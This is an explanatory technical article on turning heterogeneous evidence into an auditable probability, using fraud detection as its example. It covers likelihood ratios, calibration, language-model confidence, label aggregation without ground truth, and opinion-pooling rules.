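# Combining different information sources into one auditable decision in AI systems

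## The problem and the arithmetic of evidence

Evidence combination is the task of turning several pieces of information about one question into a single probability or decision. AI systems face it whenever their inputs differ in kind. A hospital's system may hold a scan, blood results and a doctor's note, and a bank's may hold a payment history, an email and a technical log. Probability theory gives these inputs a common unit, which they otherwise lack, and a way to record what each one added to the result.

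Suppose a bank has to decide whether a card payment is fraudulent. It has three sources, where a source is anything that supplies information relevant to the decision. A transaction model trained on past payments has given this one a high risk score. The customer wrote to the bank an hour earlier to ask about a text message requesting a security code. A device record shows that the payment came from a phone the customer has used for two years. A reader is the component that interprets one source and reports what it implies about the question. The combination rule is the fixed calculation that turns the readers' reports into one probability.

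### What an auditable decision requires

The decision is auditable only if a reviewer can see what each source reported, how much that report changed the result, and what the bank would have done without it. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (Sharma, 2026) uses the word in much the same way, to mean the ability to trace an outcome back to the model outputs, evidence and rules behind it.

A written explanation alone does not meet that standard. Sharma used a synthetic set of 6.4 million mobile payments and gave a language model cases that had received a middling score from a conventional classifier. The language model could look up the transaction, the features that drove the classifier's score, the accounts involved and similar labelled cases. On a balanced sample, it reached the right verdict 65.0% of the time, compared with 71.7% for applying a cut-off to the classifier's score. When the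 two disagreed, the language model was usually wrong, but it gave a coherent rationale each time.

European law requires something similar for the person affected. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The credit agency told her it had weighted certain data about her equally. According to the referring Austrian court, the information she received showed very good credit standing, although the actual profiling had marked her as not creditworthy. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure actually applied. Giving her only a formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted more, including the data, the formula and the value given to each factor.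 That list is closer to what an auditor needs than to what a customer needs.

### From Bayes' rule to a sum

Write H for the hypothesis that the payment is fraudulent and E for a piece of evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

where P(H | E) means the probability of H given E. The same rule holds for not-H. Dividing one equation by the other cancels P(E), which is usually the hardest term to estimate:

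P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1−p), so this equation multiplies the prior odds (those before the evidence) by a likelihood ratio to give the posterior odds (those after it). The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Taking natural logarithms turns the product into a sum:

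posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + ln(likelihood ratio)

The last term is the weight of evidence. It is positive when the evidence favours fraud, negative when it counts against fraud and zero when the evidence is irrelevant.

Suppose that 1% of payments like this one are fraudulent. Suppose also that, compared with genuine payments, fraudulent ones are 20 times as likely to have a score this high, 3 times as likely to involve such a message, and half as likely to involve a familiar phone.

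| Item | Likelihood ratio | Added to log-odds | Probability of fraud without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior of 1% | – | −4.60 | – |
| Transaction model: high score | 20 | +3.00 | 1.5% |
| Customer's message | 3 | +1.10 | 9.2% |
| Device record: familiar phone | 0.5 | −0.69 | 37.7% |
| Total | 30 | −1.19 | 23% with all three |

Log-odds of −1.19 convert back to a probability of 1/(1 + e^1.19), or about 23%. If the bank holds any payment with a probability above 20% until it has phoned the customer, it holds this one. Without the message, it would have let the payment through. The device record lowered the probability but did not change the decision.

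The logarithmic scale is convenient, and it also matters for the audit because the message's effect on this scale doesn't depend on when the bank takes it into account. The message adds 1.10 to the log-odds whether it comes before or after the transaction model, but it raises the probability by about 2 percentage points if it comes first and by 21 if it follows the model. *Weight of Evidence*, a 1985 survey by the statistician I. J. Good, shows that if a measure of evidence depends only on how probable the evidence is under H and under not-H, and the posterior depends only on this measure and the prior, then the measure must be an increasing function of the likelihood ratio. If successive pieces of evidence must also add up, the measure must be the logarithm of that ratio, in whatever unit one chooses.

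The prior is the largest number in the table. The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, in their *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), put fraud at about 0.015% of card payments by number in 2024, so a prior of 1% suits payments that an earlier check has already flagged. The likelihood ratios should then come from flagged payments too. With a prior of 0.015%, the same three reports would leave the probability of fraud below half a percent. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, favour separating the prior from the evidence because people tend to neglect base rates, and a posterior probability alone combines the two. Separating them does not fully solve the problem, because although most of the ten machine learning practitioners they interviewed could use a tool that displayed weights of evidence, some struggled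 with the idea of a prior.

### Conditional independence

The table adds weights measured separately for each source. Adding them is valid only if the sources are conditionally independent, meaning that once the true answer is known, one source's report provides no further information about another's.

Counting cases shows where the independence assumption enters. Suppose high scores occur in 60% of fraudulent payments and 3% of genuine ones, messages of this kind in 30% and 10%, and familiar phones in 40% and 80%. These figures give the likelihood ratios above. Among 100,000 flagged payments, 1,000 are fraudulent and 99,000 genuine. If the reports are independent within each group, then 1,000 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 72 fraudulent payments and 99,000 × 0.03 × 0.1 × 0.8 ≈ 238 genuine ones show all three. Of these 310 payments, 72 are fraudulent, which is 23% again. Multiplying the percentages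 requires independence both among the fraudulent payments and among the genuine ones. Good's *A List of Properties of Bayes-Turing Factors* states this double condition as a theorem.

The assumption still allows the sources to be correlated across all payments, and they will be if they are useful. With these figures, a message accompanies 10.2% of all flagged payments but 13.4% of those with a high score, only because fraud is more common among the high scores.

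The independence assumption rules out a second link between the reports that has nothing to do with fraud. Suppose that customers travelling abroad tend both to trigger high scores and to write to the bank. Then perhaps 20% of genuine payments with a high score come with a message, instead of the 10% that independence would imply. Given the high score, the message's likelihood ratio drops from 3 to 1.5. If nothing else changes, the probability of fraud falls to 13%, and the bank should let the payment through.

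Bayes' rule still holds when reports depend on each other. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues explain that the total weight of evidence is always the exact sum of the weight of the first report, the weight of the second given the first, and the weight of the third given both. But the bank can no longer measure each weight separately, and in the extreme case of double counting, where two reports share an origin, the later one may add no weight.

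### Origin in wartime codebreaking

Alan Turing developed this way of scoring evidence in 1940 or 1941 at Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking centre. Good, his main statistical assistant there, described the work in *A. M. Turing's statistical work in World War II* (1979). Turing called the likelihood ratio the "factor in favour of a hypothesis" and measured its base-10 logarithm in bans, or in tenths of a ban, called decibans. A ratio of 20 is about 13 decibans. The ban was named after Banbury, the town where the codebreakers' scoring sheets were printed. Good thought that the smallest change in evidence human intuition can perceive was about a deciban or half a deciban. The philosopher C. S. Peirce had used the phrase "weight of evidence" in 1878, though Turing did not know this. Good adopted the phrase in a 1950 book but began to reveal the wartime origin of his ideas only in 1976,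 according to *The Secret Life of I. J. Good* (Zabell, 2023).

Turing's worked example resembles the bank's. In *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (2015), the typeset edition of a declassified manuscript, he asks whether a man died of heart failure, given that he died in bed, that his father died of heart failure and that his bedroom was on the ground floor. Using invented statistics, Turing assigns the three facts 4.3, 3.8 and 10 decibans, which raise prior odds of 1 to 4 to about 16 to 1 in favour. He states the independence condition for both the men who died of heart failure and those who did not. Shortly afterwards, he adds up the evidence from successive letters of a cipher, notes that the condition does not quite hold there, and uses the sum as an approximation. The condition has not quite held for most later users of the method either, and they have had to ask how large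 the error is.

### Three designs

The bank could train one model to process all the information together, an approach known as joint processing. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at the payments company Ant International. Separate encoders produce numerical representations of the user, card and device histories, the fields of the current transaction, and a graph of links between users. Learned layers then combine these representations into one risk score. In a live test from June to October 2026, the system cut the loss rate by 37.88% relative to a regularly refitted model built from decision trees. The two systems also differed in many other ways, so this figure does not isolate the effect of joint processing.

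Han and colleagues motivate the design with a case in which a user's history looks ordinary but the device is high-risk. Adding the weights can handle that case, because the history's weight is near zero and the device's is large. Joint processing is better when the meaning of the device record depends on the history, but the steps inside the model may not correspond to any row of the table above.

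A bank that wants those rows can keep a separate reader for each source and combine their reports by a fixed rule, which machine learning researchers call late fusion. *Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution* (2025) argues for this approach in intensive care because developers can train, validate and monitor each reader separately, the system can fall back on the remaining readers when a source is missing, and each source's contribution is visible. *Multimodal Negative Learning* (2025) notes that errors are also easier to trace to the reader responsible, and *Explainable Multimodal Regression via Information Decomposition* (2025) warns that one corrupted source can badly degrade a model that merges its inputs early. However, *G²D* (2025) notes that readers trained separately may miss information that appears only when the sources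 are combined. These are all arguments about design, and how much is lost by training the readers separately varies from task to task.

The remaining design is a single joint model, which states a probability distribution over fraud, the three reports and anything else that links them, such as whether the customer is travelling. A Bayesian network expresses such a distribution as a graph of variables with conditional probabilities attached. The sum in the table is the simplest case, in which each report depends only on fraud. A classifier that works this way is called naive Bayes. *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (Alvarez-Melis, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2019) applies a naive Bayes classifier to breast tumours. In the case shown, the prior and the weights for radius and area all slightly favour benign, but the strong weights for concavity and compactness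 make the verdict malignant.

Assuming conditional independence reduces the number of probabilities to estimate. Apart from the prior, ten yes-or-no reports need 20 probabilities under this assumption, compared with 2 × (2¹⁰ − 1) = 2,046 if every possible dependence among them is allowed. A Bayesian network usually needs a number between these two, and its designer has to choose which dependencies to include and defend the choice.

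### Modularity, accuracy and transparency

A design is modular to the extent that someone can build, test, replace or remove one reader without altering the others, and that each report means the same thing whatever the other sources contain. Accuracy is how close the system's probabilities and decisions come to the truth on cases not used to build it. One common measure is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, where lower is better. Transparency is the extent to which a reviewer can see the quantities that produced a decision and recompute it from them.

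Modularity and accuracy conflict when sources interact. A familiar phone usually counts against fraud, but if the customer has just written to say that the phone was stolen, it points to fraud. A reader given only the device record cannot take the theft into account. Giving it the message as well would fix the error, but the weight in the device row would then no longer reflect the device record alone.

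Modularity does not guarantee transparency either. Anyone can inspect the +3.00 in the table, but perhaps nobody can explain why the neural network behind it gave this payment a high score. Conversely, a Bayesian network can be fully transparent without being modular, if adding one source forces its designer to re-estimate the probabilities for several others. A transparent calculation can also be wrong. In the case of the travelling customers, a reviewer could check every line of the table, find the arithmetic correct, and approve a figure of 23% when the correct figure is 13%.

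## Turning each input into a comparable piece of evidence

The likelihood ratios in the bank's table came from assumed frequencies. In practice, models and people seldom output likelihood ratios. A transaction model produces a score, a language model writes text, and a fraud investigator gives an opinion, each on its own scale. Someone has to convert these outputs to a common scale before the combination rule can add them.

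### From a report to a likelihood ratio

If a report takes only a few values, counting is enough to estimate the likelihood ratio of each. Suppose an investigator marks 70% of fraudulent payments as suspicious and 10% of genuine ones. Her "suspicious" has a likelihood ratio of 7, and her "not suspicious" has one of 0.3/0.9, or one third. If she states a probability instead, the bank also needs to know the base rate she started from. A stated 30% implies a ratio of about 42 if she started from 1%, and a ratio of 1 if she started from 30%.

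Converting a continuous score to a likelihood ratio requires a fitted model, because hardly any past case has exactly the same score. *Calculation of forensic likelihood ratios* (2016) describes two approaches. An analyst can fit one probability curve to the scores of cases where the hypothesis is true and another to the scores of cases where it is false, then divide the height of the first curve at the new score by the height of the second. Alternatively, the analyst can fit a logistic regression, which makes the log-likelihood ratio a linear function of the score.

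Forensic linguists commonly use logistic regression when they ask whether a suspect wrote a disputed text. Barlow, Nini and Manino (2026), in *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification*, explain that the leading methods output a similarity score, which can rank pairs of texts but has no meaning as a probability. The analyst therefore scores many pairs of texts by the same author and many pairs by different authors, fits the line

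log-likelihood ratio = α + β × score

and applies it to the case. Both kinds of pair are necessary. A method that looks only at the disputed text and the suspect's own writing gives no estimate of how probable the similarity would be if someone else were the author.

The pairs should also resemble the case, since people write differently in emails, reviews and threats. Barlow and colleagues point out that nobody has defined how close the resemblance must be, and that comparable texts may be rare when the document is a threat. They propose a correction that needs no calibration data and adjusts the score for the length and repetitiveness of the text. Across 15 collections of texts, the correction beat logistic regression in about 45% of tests.

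Image scores go through the same conversion. *Cross-Sensor Periocular Biometrics in a Global Pandemic* (2019) compares photographs of the area around the eye using several algorithms, each with its own range of scores. After conversion, a log-likelihood ratio of 2 means the same thing whichever algorithm produced it.

### Removing the training prior

Many classifiers already output a probability. That probability combines the evidence in the case with the prior in the data that developers used to fit the classifier, so a bank that adds it to its own prior counts two priors. Dividing one set of odds by the other recovers the evidence:

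likelihood ratio = [q / (1 − q)] / [π / (1 − π)]

where q is the classifier's output and π is the share of positive cases in the fitting data. *Forensic Activity Classification Using Digital Traces from iPhones* (2025) applies this method to a classifier that infers a person's activity from phone data, and takes π from the counts in its training set.

Suppose that a classifier fitted to equal numbers of fraudulent and genuine payments outputs 0.8. The output odds are 4 and the prior odds are 1, so the likelihood ratio is 4. Where 1% of payments are fraudulent, the posterior odds are 4 × 1/99 ≈ 0.040, which is a probability of 3.9%. A bank that took the 0.8 at face value would overstate the probability of fraud about twentyfold. The same output means something different if the fitting data had another share of fraud:

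| Share of fraud in the fitting data | Likelihood ratio for an output of 0.8 | Probability of fraud at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 3.9% |
| 20% | 16 | 13.9% |
| 1% | 396 | 80% |

The error compounds when there are several readers. Suppose three readers, all fitted at 1% prevalence, each output 1% because they found no evidence either way. Each likelihood ratio is 1, so the probability should stay at 1%. Adding the log-odds of the three outputs instead gives −13.8, which is a probability of about one in a million.

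The correction assumes that only the share of fraud has changed, so fraudulent and genuine payments each still look as they did in the fitting data. It also requires q to be calibrated, so that about 80% of cases with an output of 0.8 are positive. If the bank recalibrates the classifier on new data, π becomes the share of positive cases in that data.

### Calibration methods and their assumptions

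A calibration method fits a function from raw scores to probabilities, using labelled cases that played no part in training the classifier. Platt scaling uses a logistic curve with two parameters:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(ws + b))

where s is the score. The method assumes that the log-odds rise in a straight line with the score, as they do when the scores in each class follow normal distributions with the same spread. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) warns that Platt scaling works well only if its assumption about the scores holds, and describes an alternative, beta calibration, for scores that lie between 0 and 1.

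Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. It sorts the cases by score and merges neighbouring groups wherever the observed frequency falls, until the frequencies form a rising staircase. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) notes two drawbacks. Cases on the same step become indistinguishable, and the bottom and top steps can be exactly 0 and 1. An output of 1 corresponds to an infinite likelihood ratio, so a single source could override all the others. Users commonly clip the outputs to just inside 0 and 1, but the clipping point then determines the source's maximum weight.

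Temperature scaling divides a classifier's raw scores by a single number, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) notes that this never changes which answer ranks highest. With two possible answers, a temperature of 2 halves the log-odds, which turns a probability of 0.9 into 0.75 but leaves 0.5 unchanged. The method can therefore correct general overconfidence but not a bias towards one answer.

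*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of calibration methods in nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular data and images. For yes-or-no questions, the best methods on average were beta calibration, Platt scaling applied to log-odds, and a version of Platt scaling with a quadratic term. Standard isotonic regression did worse than a variant that replaces its steps with sloping lines. Calibration consistently improved image classifiers but hardly helped classical models on tabular data, and applying Platt scaling directly to those models' probabilities made them worse.

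Berta and colleagues ranked the methods by their effect on the Brier score. A more common measure is the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by stated probability and averages the gap between that probability and the observed frequency. A classifier that always outputs the base rate scores almost perfectly on this measure, although its likelihood ratio is always 1, so it contributes no evidence.

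Calibration can also fail when the inputs change. In *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026), text classifiers had an expected calibration error of about 0.13 on text like their training data and 0.20 to 0.23 on other text. Temperature scaling reduced these errors to about 0.05 and 0.06.

### The stated confidence of language models

When a language model reads the input, the easiest way to get a probability is to ask for one, but recent evidence suggests treating the answer as another raw score. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025. Their stated confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. The error varied with the difficulty of the question. For predictions of a person's age at death to within a year, stated confidence was 34%, while life tables put the chance of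 being right at 9.6%. On easy tests the models were underconfident, so a single temperature would not correct both errors.

Models also differ widely. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and measured Brier scores between 0.103 and 0.367. Guessing at random among the four options and stating 25% confidence each time would score 0.1875, and five models did worse.

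The gap between stated confidence and accuracy is largest on questions that someone selected for difficulty or that the model selected itself. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list open mathematical conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. On the 87 that were well posed and still open, its average stated chance was 62%, but it resolved only nine, or 10%. A list made this way will tend to include problems on which the model overestimates its chances. The stated chances still helped to rank the problems, since a resolved problem had received a higher figure than an unresolved one about 71% of the time. *Humanity's Last Exam* includes only questions that earlier models failed to answer correctly. Among the ten most accurate models on its Scale Labs leaderboard, those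 with a listed calibration error have errors of 20 to 57 points.

Part of the problem comes from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found that this training raised the expected calibration error of six open models by an average of 13 percentage points. The models were also 16 to 27 points more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own rather than the user's, depending on how the researchers elicited the confidence. This matters to an auditor because changing the prompt's layout can alter the confidence while the evidence stays the same. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' internal activations contain well-calibrated information about accuracy, but that this information is almost unrelated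 to the confidence the models state.

Developers of AI systems will usually have to measure calibration themselves. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) checked the technical reports of nine recent model families and found no calibration results in any of them.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports figures that can be used to convert a model's stated confidence into a likelihood ratio. In tests with buried evidence, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gave 118 answers with a usable confidence figure, of which 95 were right and 23 wrong. It stated a confidence of 80 to 89 for 17 of the right answers (18%) and 9 of the wrong ones (39%). The likelihood ratio is therefore about 0.46, so a stated 85% was evidence against the answer. A confidence of 90 or more had a ratio of about 1.9. Both ratios are rough because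 there were so few wrong answers. GPT-5.6 Sol put almost all its answers in the top group, so its stated confidence does little to separate right answers from wrong ones. A reader that states the same confidence whether it is right or wrong has a likelihood ratio of 1, which provides no evidence either way.

### The evidence tuple

Wu (2026), in *Split the Labor*, avoids stated confidence altogether. Wu, who works at the software company Atlassian, proposes that every reader return the same four fields, whether it is a language model, a statistical detector or a human reviewer. For the customer's message to the bank, they might look like this:

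| Field | Example | Fault it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Fraud | The reader's conclusion stays buried in prose, where the combination rule cannot use it |
| Reliability bucket | Long enough, with a grounded rationale | Someone sets the source's weight by hand instead of estimating it from outcomes |
| Rationale | The customer asks about a text message requesting a security code | A reviewer has no way to check the reader's judgment |
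| Provenance | The message's identifier and time | Someone has to reconstruct afterwards which source led to the conclusion |

A reliability bucket is a category of readings that should be about equally trustworthy. The bucket is not a probability, so the bank uses past cases to measure how often readings in each bucket are right and wrong, and calculates the likelihood ratio from those rates.

Wu assigns each reading to a bucket based on whether the source is long enough to be informative and whether the reader gave a rationale grounded in it. A reviewer can check both against the source, but cannot check a stated 85% this way. A reader is more likely to find a grounded rationale for fraud when there has been fraud, so a reading's place in the top bucket is itself weak evidence of fraud. Wu's formula leaves this out, which Wu says makes it understate the case for the hypothesis. Wu's running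 system still uses weights set by hand, so the estimated rates remain a proposal.

### Silence and rival answers

A reader that checks a source for signs of fraud and does not assert fraud still supplies evidence. In an example from Wu, a reader asserts a hypothesis 90% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false. An assertion has a likelihood ratio of 4.5 and adds 1.50 to the log-odds. Silence has a ratio of 0.1/0.8, or 0.125, and subtracts 2.08, so it is the stronger evidence. A rule that counts only votes in favour ignores silence, and the resulting error grows with the number of sources. Silence counts this way only if the reader examined the source. If a search failed to retrieve a document, its absence need not count against the hypothesis.

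Some readers have to choose one answer from several, and then a rival answer is usually stronger evidence than an abstention. Suppose that the reader of customers' messages gives three possible answers with these frequencies:

| Reader's answer | If the payment is fraudulent | If it is genuine | Likelihood ratio | Added to log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 60% | 10% | 6 | +1.79 |
| Billing dispute | 10% | 50% | 0.2 | −1.61 |
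| Insufficient evidence | 30% | 40% | 0.75 | −0.29 |

If the bank recorded both "billing dispute" and "insufficient evidence" as "not fraud", each would have a ratio of 0.4/0.9, or 0.44. That would understate how strongly "billing dispute" counts against fraud and overstate how strongly "insufficient evidence" does.

### Error rates from labelled cases

The two columns of percentages form a confusion matrix, which lists how often a reader gives each answer for each true state. When there are only two possible answers, two numbers are enough to describe the matrix. The true positive rate, or sensitivity, is the share of fraudulent payments that the reader labels fraudulent. The false positive rate is the share of genuine payments that it labels fraudulent, and specificity is one minus that rate.

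To estimate these rates, the bank runs the reader on cases with known outcomes and counts its answers. Small counts can produce extreme estimates. If a reader flags 36 of 40 fraudulent payments and none of 50 genuine ones, the estimated ratio is infinite. Wu proposes a standard remedy, which amounts to adding one flagged and one unflagged case to each group. The rates become 37/42 and 1/52, and the ratio becomes about 46. A single false alarm among the 50 genuine payments would have halved this ratio, so an auditor should see the counts as well as the ratio.

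The number of rates in a full confusion matrix grows with the square of the number of possible answers. Wu had too few labelled cases to estimate so many rates, and suggests reducing the answers for each hypothesis to three: the reader asserts it, asserts a rival or abstains. The cases used to estimate the rates must also be different from those used to test the system, or the test will overstate its performance.

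### Error rates without labels

Often nobody knows the true answers. In 1979, A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method for estimating readers' error rates from their agreements and disagreements alone. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), their original problem was to work out patients' true responses from recorded answers. The Dawid-Skene model gives each case a hidden true label and each reader a confusion matrix, and assumes that the readers' answers are independent given the true label. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) identifies this as the naive Bayes model with unknown true labels.

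The estimation goes round in a loop, which *DAiSEE* (2016) used to combine several people's labels for video clips:

1. Guess the true label of each case, for instance by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true, and calculate each reader's confusion matrix and the share of cases with each label.
3. Use those figures to recalculate the probability of each label for each case.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures settle.

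Step 3 is Bayes' rule. In the notation of *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), slightly simplified, the probability that a case has label k is proportional to

π(k) × θ₁(answer of reader 1 | k) × θ₂(answer of reader 2 | k) × …

where π(k) is the share of cases with label k and each θ comes from a reader's confusion matrix. When step 2 comes round again, each case counts towards every label in proportion to its probability.

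Suppose that half the cases are positive and that the current estimates make readers A, B and C right 90%, 80% and 60% of the time, on positive and negative cases alike. A answers yes to a case, and B and C answer no. The odds in favour of yes are 9 × 1/4 × 2/3 = 1.5, which is a probability of 60%, even though two of the three readers said no. On the next pass, this case adds 0.6 to A's count of correct yes answers and 0.4 to its count of false alarms.

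The readers can be models as well as people. *Ensemble learning using individual neonatal data for seizure detection* (2022) used the method to estimate the sensitivity and specificity of seizure detectors, and *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used it to merge labels from two language models. Two readers are too few on their own, because with yes-or-no answers the frequencies of their joint answers provide only three independent numbers, and the model has five unknowns: the share of positive cases and two error rates for each reader. Three readers provide seven numbers for seven unknowns. The GitHub study, which had two readers, started the loop from 400 human labels and assumed in advance that its readers were more often right than wrong, so its estimates depend on those labels and that assumption.

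Even then, a solution with every label reversed fits equally well, and the loop can stop at a solution that is not the best one. The model also assumes that each reader's error rates are the same on easy and hard cases, though more elaborate models relax this assumption.

### Conflicting databases

Truth discovery is the similar task of working out which entries are correct when databases disagree. *A Bayesian Approach to Discovering Truth from Conflicting Sources for Data Integration* (Zhao, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2012) illustrates it with the cast of a Harry Potter film. IMDB lists Daniel Radcliffe, Emma Watson and Rupert Grint. Netflix lists only Radcliffe. A fictional site, BadSource.com, lists Radcliffe, Watson and Johnny Depp, who was not in the film. Grint and Depp each appear in only one of the three sources, so a majority vote wrongly rejects Grint along with Depp, and a lower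 threshold accepts both.

Zhao and colleagues solve this by treating some omissions as claims. Netflix lists part of the cast, so they count its omission of Watson as a claim that she was not in the film. Hulu does not list the film at all, so they record no claim from it. By this count, Netflix and BadSource.com are each right about two of the four actors, so they would have the same score on a single accuracy measure. But they make different errors. Netflix leaves out true names but adds no false ones, so it has a sensitivity of 1/3 and a specificity of 1. BadSource.com has a sensitivity of 2/3 and a specificity of 0. With separate rates, Netflix's omission of Grint is only weak evidence that he was not in the film, while IMDB's omission of Depp is strong evidence that Depp was not.

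The Latent Truth Model of Zhao and colleagues estimates both rates for every source without labels. It first marks each entry true or false at random. It then repeatedly redraws each mark, with a probability that depends on how the sources have done on all the other entries, and averages the draws. The researchers tested a version of the model on 100 books and 100 films that they had labelled by hand. It judged 99.5% of the book authors correctly. On the films, all of which had conflicting records, it found 91% of the true directors but also accepted 15% of the false ones.

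The model needs a prior under which sources rarely add false entries. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that without this prior, the model could reverse every true and false label and still fit the data well.

### When most sources share an error

A prior of this kind can rule out a complete reversal, but it does not help much when most of the sources make the same mistakes. Suppose readers B and C both rely on one outdated register, so they always agree, and they are right 70% of the time. Reader A works independently and is right 90% of the time. The Dawid-Skene model can explain the perfect agreement between B and C only by taking their shared answer as the truth. It therefore estimates that B and C are always right and that A is right 66% of the time, which is how often A agrees with them (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3).

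This solution exactly reproduces the frequency of every combination of answers, so no statistical test on the unlabelled answers can show that it is wrong, and collecting more of them only makes the wrong estimates more precise. Copying is one cause of shared errors, but two language models with similar training data might also make the same mistake on the same sentence. A small labelled sample would reveal the problem. On 50 cases with known answers, B and C would each be wrong about 15 times, whereas this solution predicts no errors.

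## Rules for adding up the evidence

Once every reader reports on a common scale, the bank has to choose a combination rule. Suppose that two readers start from an even prior, examine independent evidence, and each report a probability of fraud of 0.9. From an even prior, 0.9 implies a likelihood ratio of 9, so Bayes' rule gives odds of 9 × 9 = 81 to 1, or 0.988. Averaging the two reports gives 0.9. Other rules in common use give other answers:

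| Rule | Both report 0.9 | One reports 0.9, the other 0.3 | Both report 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote (a report above 0.5 is a vote for fraud) | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Linear pool | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.1 |
| Multiplicative pool | 0.988 | 0.79 | 0.012 |
| Sum of log-likelihood ratios | 0.988 | 0.79 | 0.012 |
| Noisy-OR | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.19 |
| Dempster's rule | 0.988 | 0.79 | 0.012 |

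The linear pool is a weighted average of the probabilities. The logarithmic pool, also called the geometric pool, raises each probability to a power, multiplies the results and rescales them so that the probabilities of all the answers sum to 1. The powers are the readers' weights, which sum to 1, so for a yes-or-no question this is the same as taking a weighted average of the log-odds. The multiplicative pool multiplies the probabilities without the powers.

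Multiplying the readers' probabilities gives the same result as summing their log-likelihood ratios here only because the prior is even. With any other prior, the product counts the prior once for each reader, so Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, divide out the extra copies. If both readers started at 0.01 and reached 0.9, the combined odds are then about 8,000 to 1. If both started at 0.9 and stayed there, neither has found any evidence, and the combined probability is still 0.9.

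### What each pool preserves

The linear pool preserves unanimity, meaning that if all the readers hold the same opinion, the pooled opinion is the same. It is also eventwise independent, meaning that the pooled probability of fraud depends only on the probabilities of fraud that the readers report. Dietrich and List note that when there are more than two possible answers, only linear pools have both properties.

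The logarithmic pool lacks eventwise independence, so its result can depend on how the bank divides up the possibilities. In an example from Elkin and Pettigrew's *Opinion Pooling* (2024), two forecasters both give a 50% chance of no rain. One gives heavy rain 1/6 and light rain 1/3, and the other gives the reverse. Pooling "rain" against "no rain" leaves the chance of no rain at 50%, but pooling the three outcomes raises it to about 51%. Multiplying the forecasters' probabilities for each of the three outcomes, without correcting for the prior, raises it to 69%. Splitting "fraud" into "stolen card" and "account takeover" could change the bank's results in the same way.

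In return, the logarithmic pool is externally Bayesian, which means that if all the readers learn the same new fact, the result is the same whether they update before pooling or the bank updates the pooled probability afterward. Suppose the readers who reported 0.9 and 0.3 had not yet seen the customer's message, which has a likelihood ratio of 3.

| Rule | Both readers update, then the bank pools | The bank pools, then updates |
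|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 76% | 82% |
| Logarithmic pool | 85% | 85% |
| Multiplicative pool | 97% | 92% |

This holds because updating multiplies each reader's odds by 3, and the logarithmic pool raises these factors to powers that sum to 1, so their product is 3 again. The multiplicative pool raises each factor to the power 1, so it counts the message twice when both readers update. If only one reader updates, it gives the consistent answer of 92%. Dietrich and List call this property individualwise Bayesianity and prove that only multiplicative pools have it.

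Elkin and Pettigrew say that all multiplicative rules are externally Bayesian, which seems to contradict the table. The two differ because Elkin and Pettigrew consider facts that simply rule out some of the possibilities. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) shows that, for such facts, pooling and updating give the same result in either order, whatever the weights. For evidence that only makes some possibilities more likely, the weights must sum to 1 for this to hold.

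External Bayesianity matters to an auditor because without it, someone could influence a decision by choosing when to disclose a fact. But Elkin and Pettigrew doubt that it is always desirable. They imagine two equally expert racegoers, one who thought a horse had very likely won yesterday and one who thought this very unlikely. When a newspaper reports that the horse won, the first racegoer should get more weight, but external Bayesianity normally keeps the weights fixed. A formula published by Howard Raiffa in 1968 multiplies each person's weight by the probability they had given to the new fact. In the bank's example, where the message accompanies 30% of fraudulent payments and 10% of genuine ones, this changes equal weights to 64% and 36%, and the linear pool then gives 82% whether pooling comes before or after updating. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) also rejects external Bayesianity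 for people with different priors and proposes a weaker property that linear pooling satisfies.

### When to average and when to multiply

Dietrich and List argue that the choice of rule depends on where the opinions came from. Suppose several climate experts all give a probability of 0.9. If they have studied the same information, their agreement adds no evidence and the combined probability should be 0.9. If each started from a much lower prior and moved to 0.9 because of separate private evidence, the combined probability should be above 0.9.

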